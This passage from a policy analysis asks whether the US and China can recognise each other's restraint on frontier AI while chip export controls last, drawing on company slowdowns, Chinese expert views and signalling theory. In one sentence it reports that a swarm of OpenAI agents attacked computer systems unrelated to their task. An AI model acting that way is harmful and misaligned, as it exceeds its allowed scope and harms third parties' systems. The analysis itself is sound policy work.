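But the policy restrains chip purchases, and Beijing does not seem to want the same restraint in training. According to AsiaOne's account of the July permission, companies could get H200s for training, but Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. If it had wanted to limit its most capable models, it could have allowed H200s for inference and kept them out of training. That arrangement makes sense for a government that wants to support its own chipmakers without delaying its best models more than it has to.

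Self-reliance also explains the Hong Kong stockpile better than security does, since a back door would work as well in Hong Kong as in Shenzhen. The policy may be working. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), congressional testimony from April, cites an estimate that Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. American export controls also contributed to that change. If China is giving up some speed now to go faster later, the United States would be making a mistake by slowing down in response.

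The stockpile suggests that Beijing is not convinced the next year will permanently decide who leads in AI, since a government that believed this would hardly leave 600,000 good chips in storage. Beijing may think the contest will last much longer, or care more about winning it with its own hardware. Or the officials who control chip imports may not think much about frontier models at all.

The refusals also make it easy to overestimate China's capacity. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by May. If each could buy 100,000 H200s, the approvals would cover a million chips, yet several of the largest companies had received only about 10,000 each by November. An analyst who counted approvals would credit these companies with far more chips than they had received, and might conclude that a company was holding back when it was using every chip it had.

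### Does Beijing want the most powerful models?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers do not aim for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They would rather see AI used widely across the economy.

Chan attributes this strategy both to Beijing's priorities and to shortages of computing power and capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

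Dates help a little in separating the two causes. Chan traces the emphasis on applications back to a national plan from 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls, so the chip shortage can't have created it. But the same plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI. Beijing probably does prefer applications, but it is much less clear that it would hold its companies back from the frontier if they had enough chips to reach it.

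### Rules that can delay a model

China regulates its AI companies, in some respects more closely than the United States does. It has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have also had to complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities.

These requirements can delay a launch, which makes release dates harder to interpret, because observers abroad cannot tell a finished model awaiting approval from one delayed by a lack of chips. The requirements do not limit training, since the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. Until recently, Chinese regulation focused mainly on the content AI might produce. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in September 2026 that regulators had turned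 that year to what AI does, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and ways to manage them, shows the same shift. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as more of a declaration of goals and principles. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in it about people abusing open-source models and about losing control of AI. The third edition, released in September 2026, addresses autonomous agents, the cybersecurity threat from frontier models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

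The framework shows that people with influence over Chinese policy take seriously some of the same dangers that American AI companies do. However, it is non-binding guidance, and nothing reported about the third edition amounts to a cap on training compute. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, although the government said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one.

Open-source models are a useful test of whether the framework changes behaviour. Less than a year after version 2.0 warned about them, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download. It was then the largest open model in the world. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, presented it as an example of national strength. Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, so a government seriously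 worried about K3 would have had good reason to stop the release.

### Has a Chinese developer held a model back for safety?

No Chinese developer appears to have publicly withheld or delayed a major model on safety grounds. The publicly known delays, including those of DeepSeek's R2 and Z.AI's GLM-5.5, have other reported causes, such as difficulties with Chinese chips and American defences against distillation.

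That is weaker evidence of recklessness than it may seem. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, so by the time a Chinese company finishes a model, an American company has often released something at least as capable. Withholding the Chinese model would then prevent less harm, although an open model carries some risks that a closed one does not. A company that has never led the field has also had to decide less often whether a new ability is too dangerous to release.

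Outsiders might not hear about a withheld model. OpenAI announced that it was dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, but a Chinese company that dropped a model after regulators discouraged it would have little reason to say so publicly.

### What Chinese advisers say about slowing down

On 2 December 2026, just after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace at the frontier, several prominent Chinese experts discussed the question at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, replied that "development is paramount." Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao opposed restricting development over one worry or another.

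Gao allowed an exception for systems that could exceed their original design or change their own goals. This exception resembles the limits that Schelling thought rivals could settle on without talking, because it concerns a kind of system rather than an amount of computing. But an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a laboratory was respecting such a limit, and a country that cannot yet build these systems gives up nothing by promising not to build them.

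Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. But Gong also wanted mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, was the most cautious of the three. Xue warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

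*专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, left out Gao's remark and instead emphasised a call by Harry Shum, who chairs the host university's council, to turn broad principles into clear laws and responsibilities. Gao and the other panellists advise the government or run institutes and do not set policy, so their remarks do not amount to a decision by Beijing.

China's leaders have also spoken about the dangers. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for constant improvement in measures to "forestall loss of control", along with laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection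 does not show how typical they are, but Xi's position in the Chinese system gives his statement unusual weight.

Xi, Xue and Gong all call for better control of AI, but in the statements cited here, none of them asks Chinese companies to train smaller models or delay training. This helps explain why Gabriel Wagner, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, saw more common ground than people assume between Beijing and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

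### Why claim restraint, and why deny it?

Gao and Gong did not present China's slower pace as caution, even though a government short of chips can claim restraint without sacrificing anything. Beijing might not want to make that claim either, for several reasons. Americans who favour export controls would treat any admission that China had slowed, whatever the stated reason, as proof that the controls work. The admission could also look weak at home, where local governments are offering AI companies funding and cheaper rent. And some analysts already regard the controls as a slowdown that Washington has forced on China. If officials in Beijing agree, they will see an American request for restraint as a request to accept the same burden twice.

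Another possibility is that Chinese advisers reject a slowdown simply because they think it would be a bad idea. The chip policy and Chinese companies' evident desire to train larger models are both consistent with that, and the easiest explanation for what Gao said is that he meant it.

Still, a denial should not change an observer's estimate much. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is restrained. The official expects 60% of restrained governments to deny holding back, because they do not want to look weak, and 90% of unrestrained ones to deny it. Of 1,000 such rivals, 120 restrained and 720 unrestrained ones would deny it, so a denial should lower the official's estimate from 20% to about 14%. If both kinds of government always denied it, the estimate would stay at 20%.

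On the same assumptions, the absence of a denial would be more informative. Eighty restrained rivals and 80 unrestrained ones would issue no denial, so the official's estimate of the chance of restraint should rise to 50%. But keeping quiet is easy, and if unrestrained governments learned that silence made them look cautious, more of them would keep quiet. Silence would soon be much weaker evidence of restraint.

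Tacit restraint can last when it is easy to see, as it was when the United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing nuclear weapons. Chinese restraint on AI would be harder to recognize. If Beijing quietly told its companies not to train models above a certain size, Washington would attribute the result to a shortage of chips, and nobody in Beijing would contradict it. With the H200 directives of January 2026, China visibly turned down something useful for AI without explaining why, and observers did not propose caution about AI as a motive. If Beijing had meant the directives as a gesture of restraint, Washington would have missed it.

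Publicly denying restraint does more damage than staying silent, because it gives Americans who oppose a slowdown a reason to say that China would not respond to one, and it makes a later change of course more embarrassing for Beijing. A government could still deny restraint in public and explain it in private, although the restraint would then no longer be purely tacit. The two governments may have a channel for such talks. After the summit between Xi and President Trump in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. But Kanchwala describes the status of both as unclear, and the senior officials who might have followed up on them did not appear to do so when Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen in November.

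## How are American slowdowns read in China?

When an American company slows down, officials in Beijing can rule out export controls as the cause, because no foreign government is keeping the best chips from American developers. Officials in Washington have to consider that explanation when a Chinese company slows down. Of the explanations that remain for American slowdowns, the Chinese officials, journalists and academics who wrote about the subject in 2026 mostly favoured commercial or strategic ones. They wrote more about American appeals for a slower pace than about the models that American companies actually held back. An appeal is much weaker evidence of restraint than a delay, since a company can publish one and change nothing else.

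### Calls for a slower pace

The main series of appeals began on 4 June 2026 with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, now wrote more than 80% of the company's new code, and warned that AI might be able to build its own successors before most institutions were ready. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development.

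The offer depended on several well-funded laboratories in more than one country stopping on the same terms, with each able to check that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to join such a pause. They wrote that a pause by one laboratory "accomplishes much less", because it would only change which company was in front. They also conceded that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

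In July, employees of the leading AI companies, among others, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that the statement asked for the ability to slow development later, not a pause now. One signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than the current one.

Observers in Beijing would find a slowdown like Ball's almost impossible to recognise. Suppose American AI progress now runs at a speed of 100, AI-assisted research could raise it to 500, and the companies agree to stop at 300. They would be giving up 200 points of possible speed, but from abroad they would appear to have tripled their pace.

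Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that he hoped developers would slow down voluntarily. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei added that "pacing does not mean halting" training or technical progress.

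In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to be stricter with China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that the United States sell China neither powerful AI chips nor chipmaking equipment. Amodei also wanted action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, explains how these requests fit the plan. Amodei thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because China would overtake them if they slowed by more.

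American companies could then slow down by a total of somewhere between two and eight months before losing their lead, based on the measurements discussed earlier. If tighter chip controls delayed Chinese developers by another four months, American companies would have four more months to work on safety. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that China was being asked to accept delays so that American companies could be more cautious.

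The heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, made similar appeals the same weekend, but the American government rejected the idea. President Trump said in a phone call broadcast to an audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge over China if it adopted a moratorium.

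In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving other AI systems. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June his company had said that it would probably join a verified pause, so a sceptical reader in Beijing could see this as a retreat. Amodei said that his theory had stayed the same but everything was happening faster.

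### What the companies actually held back

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and wide access would be dangerous. About 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, could use it, and in June Anthropic extended access to about 150.

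In August OpenAI locked down a model called Astra after deciding it had reached the "critical" danger threshold in the company's safety rules. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI as consciously slowing its development at this point, though Altman still meant to release Astra soon. In September, as described at the start, OpenAI decided to drop GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 24 November Axios reported on models that American companies were holding back. Six days later, alongside Amodei's second essay, Anthropic announced two limits on itself (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It would also delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

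| Date (2026) | Company | Step | Activity it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Gives only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview | Release |
| August | OpenAI | Locks down Astra and slows development | Use and development |
| September | OpenAI | Drops GPT-6.1 Astra | Release |
| November | Anthropic | Waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next | Internal use |
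| November | Anthropic | Postpones pretraining by at least six weeks | Training |

A model that the public cannot use may still be speeding up its owner's research. In March, before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Even so, Chinese officials who took the absence of a public launch as a sign that Anthropic had slowed down would have been badly wrong about its research. The November limits are the first on the list to apply directly to what Anthropic does with its own models.

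One interruption in 2026 was plainly forced on the company involved. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to order the company to cut off every user who was not an American national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all customers. The government had chosen to restrict who could use the models, but it did not order Anthropic to train more slowly. Chinese observers who knew only that two leading American models had been withdrawn within days of their launch could easily have mistaken the effect of an export control for caution on Anthropic's part.

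### Is failing a safety test a choice?

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra partly out of restraint and partly because it lacked know-how. Which reason mattered more depends on whether OpenAI would have sold the model if the company had no safety standard.

Knowing whether OpenAI's release standard had changed would help to settle this. If OpenAI had previously released models with similar faults, it had chosen to become stricter. If the standard was the same and GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessors, the delay looks more like an engineering failure. To tell which, an outsider would need test results for several models, measured in the same way.

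A standard is also more convincing when the company set it in advance. In 2025 OpenAI promised that if its models reached the critical threshold, it would halt further development until it had strong safeguards. When it invoked that threshold in August 2026, it was at least applying a standard it had already set. But OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold and when the safeguards are good enough.

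Mythos Preview is a clearer case of choice than GPT-6.1 Astra, because dozens of outside organisations were using it, so Anthropic had clearly built a working model. But a company would also limit access if it lacked the chips to serve a demanding model to millions of people, or if it wanted to impress large customers before a wider launch. The episode shows that Anthropic kept a powerful model from most buyers, but it is weaker evidence that danger was the only reason.

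### The commercial reading

Within two weeks of the June appeal, Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published a long analysis of it, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). It connects the appeal to Anthropic's plan to go public. In late May the company had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June it confidentially filed a draft registration for a listing, and the appeal appeared three days later.

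The Fudan researchers argued that a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from its competitors and adds to its value, so the weeks before a listing are a good time to reinforce it. They also pointed out that figures offered as evidence of danger can serve as advertising. For example, an investor who reads that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code learns that it is very good at coding. They noted that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but launched a similar initiative when his company's valuation was at its peak.

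Fudan University researchers thought the proposals in a policy essay that Amodei published in June would "overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests". In September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance told the *Global Times* that Chinese open-source models were competing with Anthropic's closed ones on price and performance, and that Amodei wanted restrictions on Chinese companies to protect his company's advantage.

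Many Americans had said similar things. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wanted rules that would hamper its competitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company rejects the charge. After the June appeal, Sacks argued that Anthropic wanted government intervention to protect its own position and suppress cheaper open-source models. Xiao made a similar argument three months later. Altman had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" before he appealed for a slowdown himself in September, when OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares.

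In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its own listing. Karpf did not think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. National rivalry therefore can't fully explain the commercial reading in China. Altman, as a competitor, and Sacks, as a member of an administration that opposed a slowdown, had interests of their own, but Karpf had no such obvious stake.

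The coincidence of dates is weaker evidence than it looks. The Fudan paper itself describes regular warnings from Anthropic, including threat reports, the Mythos Preview announcement and a forecast by Clark in early May. If a company publishes such a warning about once a month, the chance that one falls within three days of any given date is almost one in four. The listing may still have influenced the content of the June appeal or how prominently the company promoted it.

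Amodei addressed the 2023 letter in his September essay, three months after the Fudan paper. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. The argument is reasonable, but it is hard to check whether it was his reason at the time.

The Fudan researchers saw the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after the appeal, as inconsistent with it. This is the least persuasive part of their case. Anthropic had offered to pause if other developers verifiably did the same, and none had. A sincere company and a cynical one would both have gone ahead on 9 June, so the release is very weak evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere. The appeal was also about future development, and the models must have been trained before 4 June.

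Evidence that safety cost Anthropic money should count against the commercial reading. In early 2026 the company refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said would reduce its revenue for the year by billions of dollars. The Fudan researchers treat the dispute as another part of the company's public image. They may be right that it helped the brand, but if profitable and unprofitable decisions both count as marketing, nothing Anthropic does could count as caution. American officials reasoned similarly about Iraq when they took an empty site as proof of good concealment.

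Anthropic's share price gave some support to the commercial reading in November. The shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day the company announced the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait. If investors reward a company for slowing down, the slowdown involves less sacrifice and is less informative about the company's motives. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had already risen at least 10% before Amodei's essay, from below $83 the week before to the roughly $91.50 implied by the 8% rise.

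The commercial reading is probably partly right, but slowing down to please investors is still restraint, even if it lasts only as long as investors reward it.

### The strategic reading

Other Chinese commentators saw the appeals as an attempt to keep the United States ahead. They had some grounds for this even before September. In May, Anthropic's *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership* had urged Washington to tighten controls on computing power and disrupt distillation while there was still a chance to "lock in that lead". Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that the company had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue.

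The first official Chinese statement that journalists linked to Amodei's September essay was probably a response to American accusations about distillation. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But the ministry had used almost the same words about the distillation accusations on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared (People's Daily, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Even so, that statement accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in computing power, so ministry officials were already inclined to see American AI policy as an effort to stay ahead.

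The foreign ministry responded to the September appeals in general terms. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo did not accuse Amodei of trying to preserve an American lead or say whether China would consider slowing down.

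State media were blunter. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) reprints an article from the same newspaper, in which the technology commentator Xiang Ligang found it contradictory for Amodei to ask for both China's cooperation and restrictions to slow China down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, thought people in Beijing would naturally ask what such cooperation could look like.

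The essay supports this reading. Amodei wrote that his measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", so Chinese commentators could find the motive in the essay itself.

But a wish to stay ahead does not explain why Amodei wanted American companies to slow down. Someone who cared only about the lead would restrict China's chips and let American developers go as fast as they could. That was close to the position of Trump and Johnson, and it is why they rejected his proposal. Some American critics, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought he was helping China. The plan's effect on the American lead would depend on how much it slowed each country's companies. If American companies slowed by four months and the controls slowed Chinese companies by six, the lead would grow by two months, and if the figures were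 reversed, it would shrink by two.

Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported a different answer from Chinese experts, who thought that the companies calling for a slowdown and the officials refusing one shared the aim of containing China. Both groups did want to stay ahead. But if calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as signs of containment, neither helps an observer tell whether America is restraining itself. Jervis's suggestion that governments see their rivals as more coordinated than they are fits this case well, since Amodei was suing the US government at the start of the year and the president was mocking him in September.

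The later, more careful part of the Fudan paper argues that states now treat AI as essential to national power and increasingly set its pace, so a company's promise to slow down means little unless its government enforces it. The paper also describes Anthropic as deeply involved in American national security, citing a surveillance ban that protects Americans but not foreigners and a *Financial Times* report that the company sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use Mythos, including for offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official who knew this would have good reason to doubt that a model withheld from the public was also withheld from the American government.

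Events in November made the strategic reading look stronger. Amodei had asked Washington to restrict China's use of foreign data centres, and on 19 November the Commerce Department did so. The department had long been working on the rule, so his essay was probably not the cause. Still, a Chinese official checking in early December which parts of his plan had taken effect would have found a binding new limit on Chinese companies and mainly voluntary steps on the American side.

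Chinese suspicion of American motives coexisted with concern about the dangers of AI. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA, said that Chinese safety researchers were very concerned about cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, called for more government oversight of AI in the same week that the foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering. Chen's stated worry was about threats to the Communist Party's control. This differs from the danger Amodei described, but it could also justify a slower pace.

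### Disbelief that anyone will slow down

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, predicted in September that "no company will actually slow down." Ma thought each company wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. This goes further than the commercial and strategic readings, which both allow that a company might slow down if it benefited.

Ma had good grounds at the time. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said then that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". The June appeal made the same argument. The Fudan researchers had also warned that companies could announce a slowdown and carry on in private, since no independent body could check.

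Taken literally, Ma's prediction has not held up. OpenAI dropped a model in the month he made it, although that case is ambiguous. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is a clearer counterexample, because it limits training and the company announced it without waiting for others to do the same. The postponement also contradicts Kaplan's reasoning in February.

The six-week delay is also small, at a little under half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in early December. It reduces the American lead by less than six weeks, because OpenAI and Google kept training when Anthropic stopped. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted for itself is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone, which is partly what Ma would have expected.

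Chinese observers also have to consider whether Anthropic could have started pretraining in November. A company waiting for new chips, or for the results of earlier experiments, might have to put off pretraining until January and could present the wait as caution. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit may be able to find out whether it was ready. If they confirm that it was ready and waited anyway, Beijing will still have to decide whether to believe evaluators invited by an American company.

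## Do export controls make restraint impossible to signal?

Four claims together make a strong case that China and the United States cannot practise tacit restraint while chip controls last:

1. When the controls set China's pace, a China that wants to go slowly looks the same as a China that wants to race.
2. American officials credit their own controls when China slows down.
3. The controls give China a reason to hide how much computing power it has, so nobody abroad can tell whether it is using all of it.
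4. Americans who propose a slowdown also ask for tighter controls, so in Beijing the proposal looks like an attempt to lock in a lead.

If all four claims are true, Washington can't see Chinese restraint and Beijing doesn't believe in American restraint, so neither government has anything to reciprocate. Each claim is partly true, but they apply mainly to the pace of training, and a country can hold back on other things.

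Recognising restraint matters only if a government would respond to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes an argument by several researchers that the AI race is a trust dilemma and not, as many assume, a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather pause if the other pauses, but races if it doubts that the other will pause.

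Suppose a government values a joint pause at 4, racing against a paused rival at 3, a mutual race at 2 and pausing alone at 0. It should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause too. In the earlier example with 1,000 rivals, slow progress raised the belief in restraint to 71% when constraints never bound, but only to 31% when they bound half the time. On these numbers, a chip shortage could by itself turn a joint pause into a race. If racing against a paused rival were worth 5, the government would race however much it trusted its rival, so better signals would not change its decision.

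### Choices that a chip shortage does not hide

Chip controls limit how fast a country can train models and how many users it can serve. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight releases, points out that they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. A chip shortage also gives a developer another reason to publish, because other people can then run the model on their own chips. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, a lack of chips would be a poor explanation.

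Profit would be a better explanation for withholding a model, since a company can charge for access to a closed one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) observed in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary, and nobody took this for caution. Withholding would be stronger evidence of restraint if it depended more on how dangerous a model was than on how profitable it was. For example, a developer might publish a valuable coding model but withhold one that was unusually good at breaking into computers.

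Cyber operations and military planning can also use older models, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A state that declined to use AI for hacking would therefore be making a choice, even under tight controls. American companies and agencies that defend networks might notice fewer attacks, but they might also notice fewer if attackers had learned to hide better. It would be even harder for outsiders to notice that an army had left a model out of its planning software.

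Even in training, the limit on China's computing power depends partly on Beijing's choices. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the controls as raising the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China. China can still get more computing power by renting, smuggling or building it, and Beijing decides how hard to try. To signal restraint, it could prosecute smugglers or forbid companies to rent foreign chips for large training runs, steps that a government determined to race would be reluctant to take. Washington noticed when Beijing turned away H200 chips, but self-reliance explained that decision better than caution. To rule out self-reliance as the motive, Beijing would also have to limit training on Chinese-made chips.

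A country short of chips also gives up more when it uses some of them for safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical model of a pause between two AI powers, assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power used for it. Under that assumption, if two laboratories each moved 500 chips from improving their models to safety research, one that had 20,000 research chips would become about 1% slower, while one that had 2,000 would become about 13% slower. The same safety programme is therefore stronger evidence of restraint in a Chinese laboratory than in an American one with more chips.

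Outsiders would need to see the programme. Some safety work also has commercial value because customers want models that follow instructions, but testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons has less. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A laboratory that began regular tests and published the results would therefore stand out.

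### Would Washington credit the controls anyway?

American officials will probably attribute slower Chinese training to their own policy, for the reasons that Jervis and others gave. Anthropic reasons similarly. It calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the small remaining gap to Chinese talent, loopholes and distillation. By this reasoning, the controls are working if the gap is wide and need tightening if it is narrow. Anthropic has some evidence for its view, including Chinese executives' complaints about chips, but it is hard to say what size of gap would count against the controls.

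However, officials can attribute behaviour to the controls only if a lack of chips could plausibly cause it. A shortage does not make a company test its models for dangerous biological knowledge or keep a hacking model private. An official who sees such behaviour has to consider other causes, including caution.

American officials also disagree about the controls. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats Washington's repeated loosening of chip rules as a sign that the US government has not consistently chosen to race. Officials who want to sell chips to China have a reason to doubt that the controls explain China's pace, though they may prefer to say that Chinese companies can manage without American chips. A signal doesn't have to persuade everyone at once, since Reagan and Shultz changed their minds about Soviet intentions before the intelligence agencies did.

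### Why China might hide its chips

Other countries can't tell that China is holding back unless they have some idea of its capacity. But a company that reveals its chips may also reveal how it got them. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Anthropic. An honest inventory of Chinese data centres would help prosecutors find more such cases and show the Commerce Department which routes to close.

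Arms control has a similar difficulty. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to show compliance can threaten a state's security. Export controls add to this danger because the country China would have to reassure is also looking for ways to reduce China's supply of chips.

China could still signal restraint without revealing everything. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips, 20,000 of which it smuggled. It could show foreign visitors the 30,000 lawful ones and use only 10,000 of those for training. The visitors would know that it could have used at least 20,000 more, even if they didn't know its total.

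The weakness is that the company might be training a secret model on the smuggled chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, so 20,000 hidden ones would be enough for a serious effort. A company that needs customers has little reason to keep its best model secret for long, but a government laboratory might do so. This is the hardest of the four claims to answer, because unused capacity in one data centre does not prove that another is idle.

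### A leader's slack and a leader's motives

American restraint is easier to recognize than Chinese restraint in one respect. If American AI development slows, Beijing can rule out foreign chip controls as the cause, though not a lack of money, electricity or know-how.

The US government can also make American companies' choices harder to interpret. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the order that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. The government sent a second letter on 26 June that exempted some trusted partners and the company's foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. An observer abroad who found that model unavailable in July could not tell from this alone whether the company or the government had chosen to withhold it.

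The larger problem is that Beijing has good reason to suspect the motives behind a proposal that combines an American slowdown with tighter controls on China, as Amodei's September essay did. Combining the two makes the plan easier to defend in Washington, but it also makes Beijing less likely to believe it.

To show that it was not mainly protecting its lead, the US government could promise to add no new chip controls while both countries held back. China might use the time to catch up, and a government that cared mainly about its lead would be less willing to take that risk. In Kydd's model of reassurance, a state becomes believable by being willing to take such risks. Even so, Chinese officials would want to know what the United States planned to do with whatever lead it kept.

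### Could the United States promise not to use its lead?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could credibly promise restraint. By "restraint" they mean not using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if the United States easily could. A country could practise this kind of restraint while developing AI as fast as possible.

Patell and Guest worry about preventive war. Some writers expect powerful AI to give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let the owner get its way indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, but think a government that feared a rival would gain such an advantage might attack first. They call using the advantage to threaten a country's survival "trampling".

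One way to reassure a rival is a costly signal, and they distinguish four types by when the sender pays.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base |
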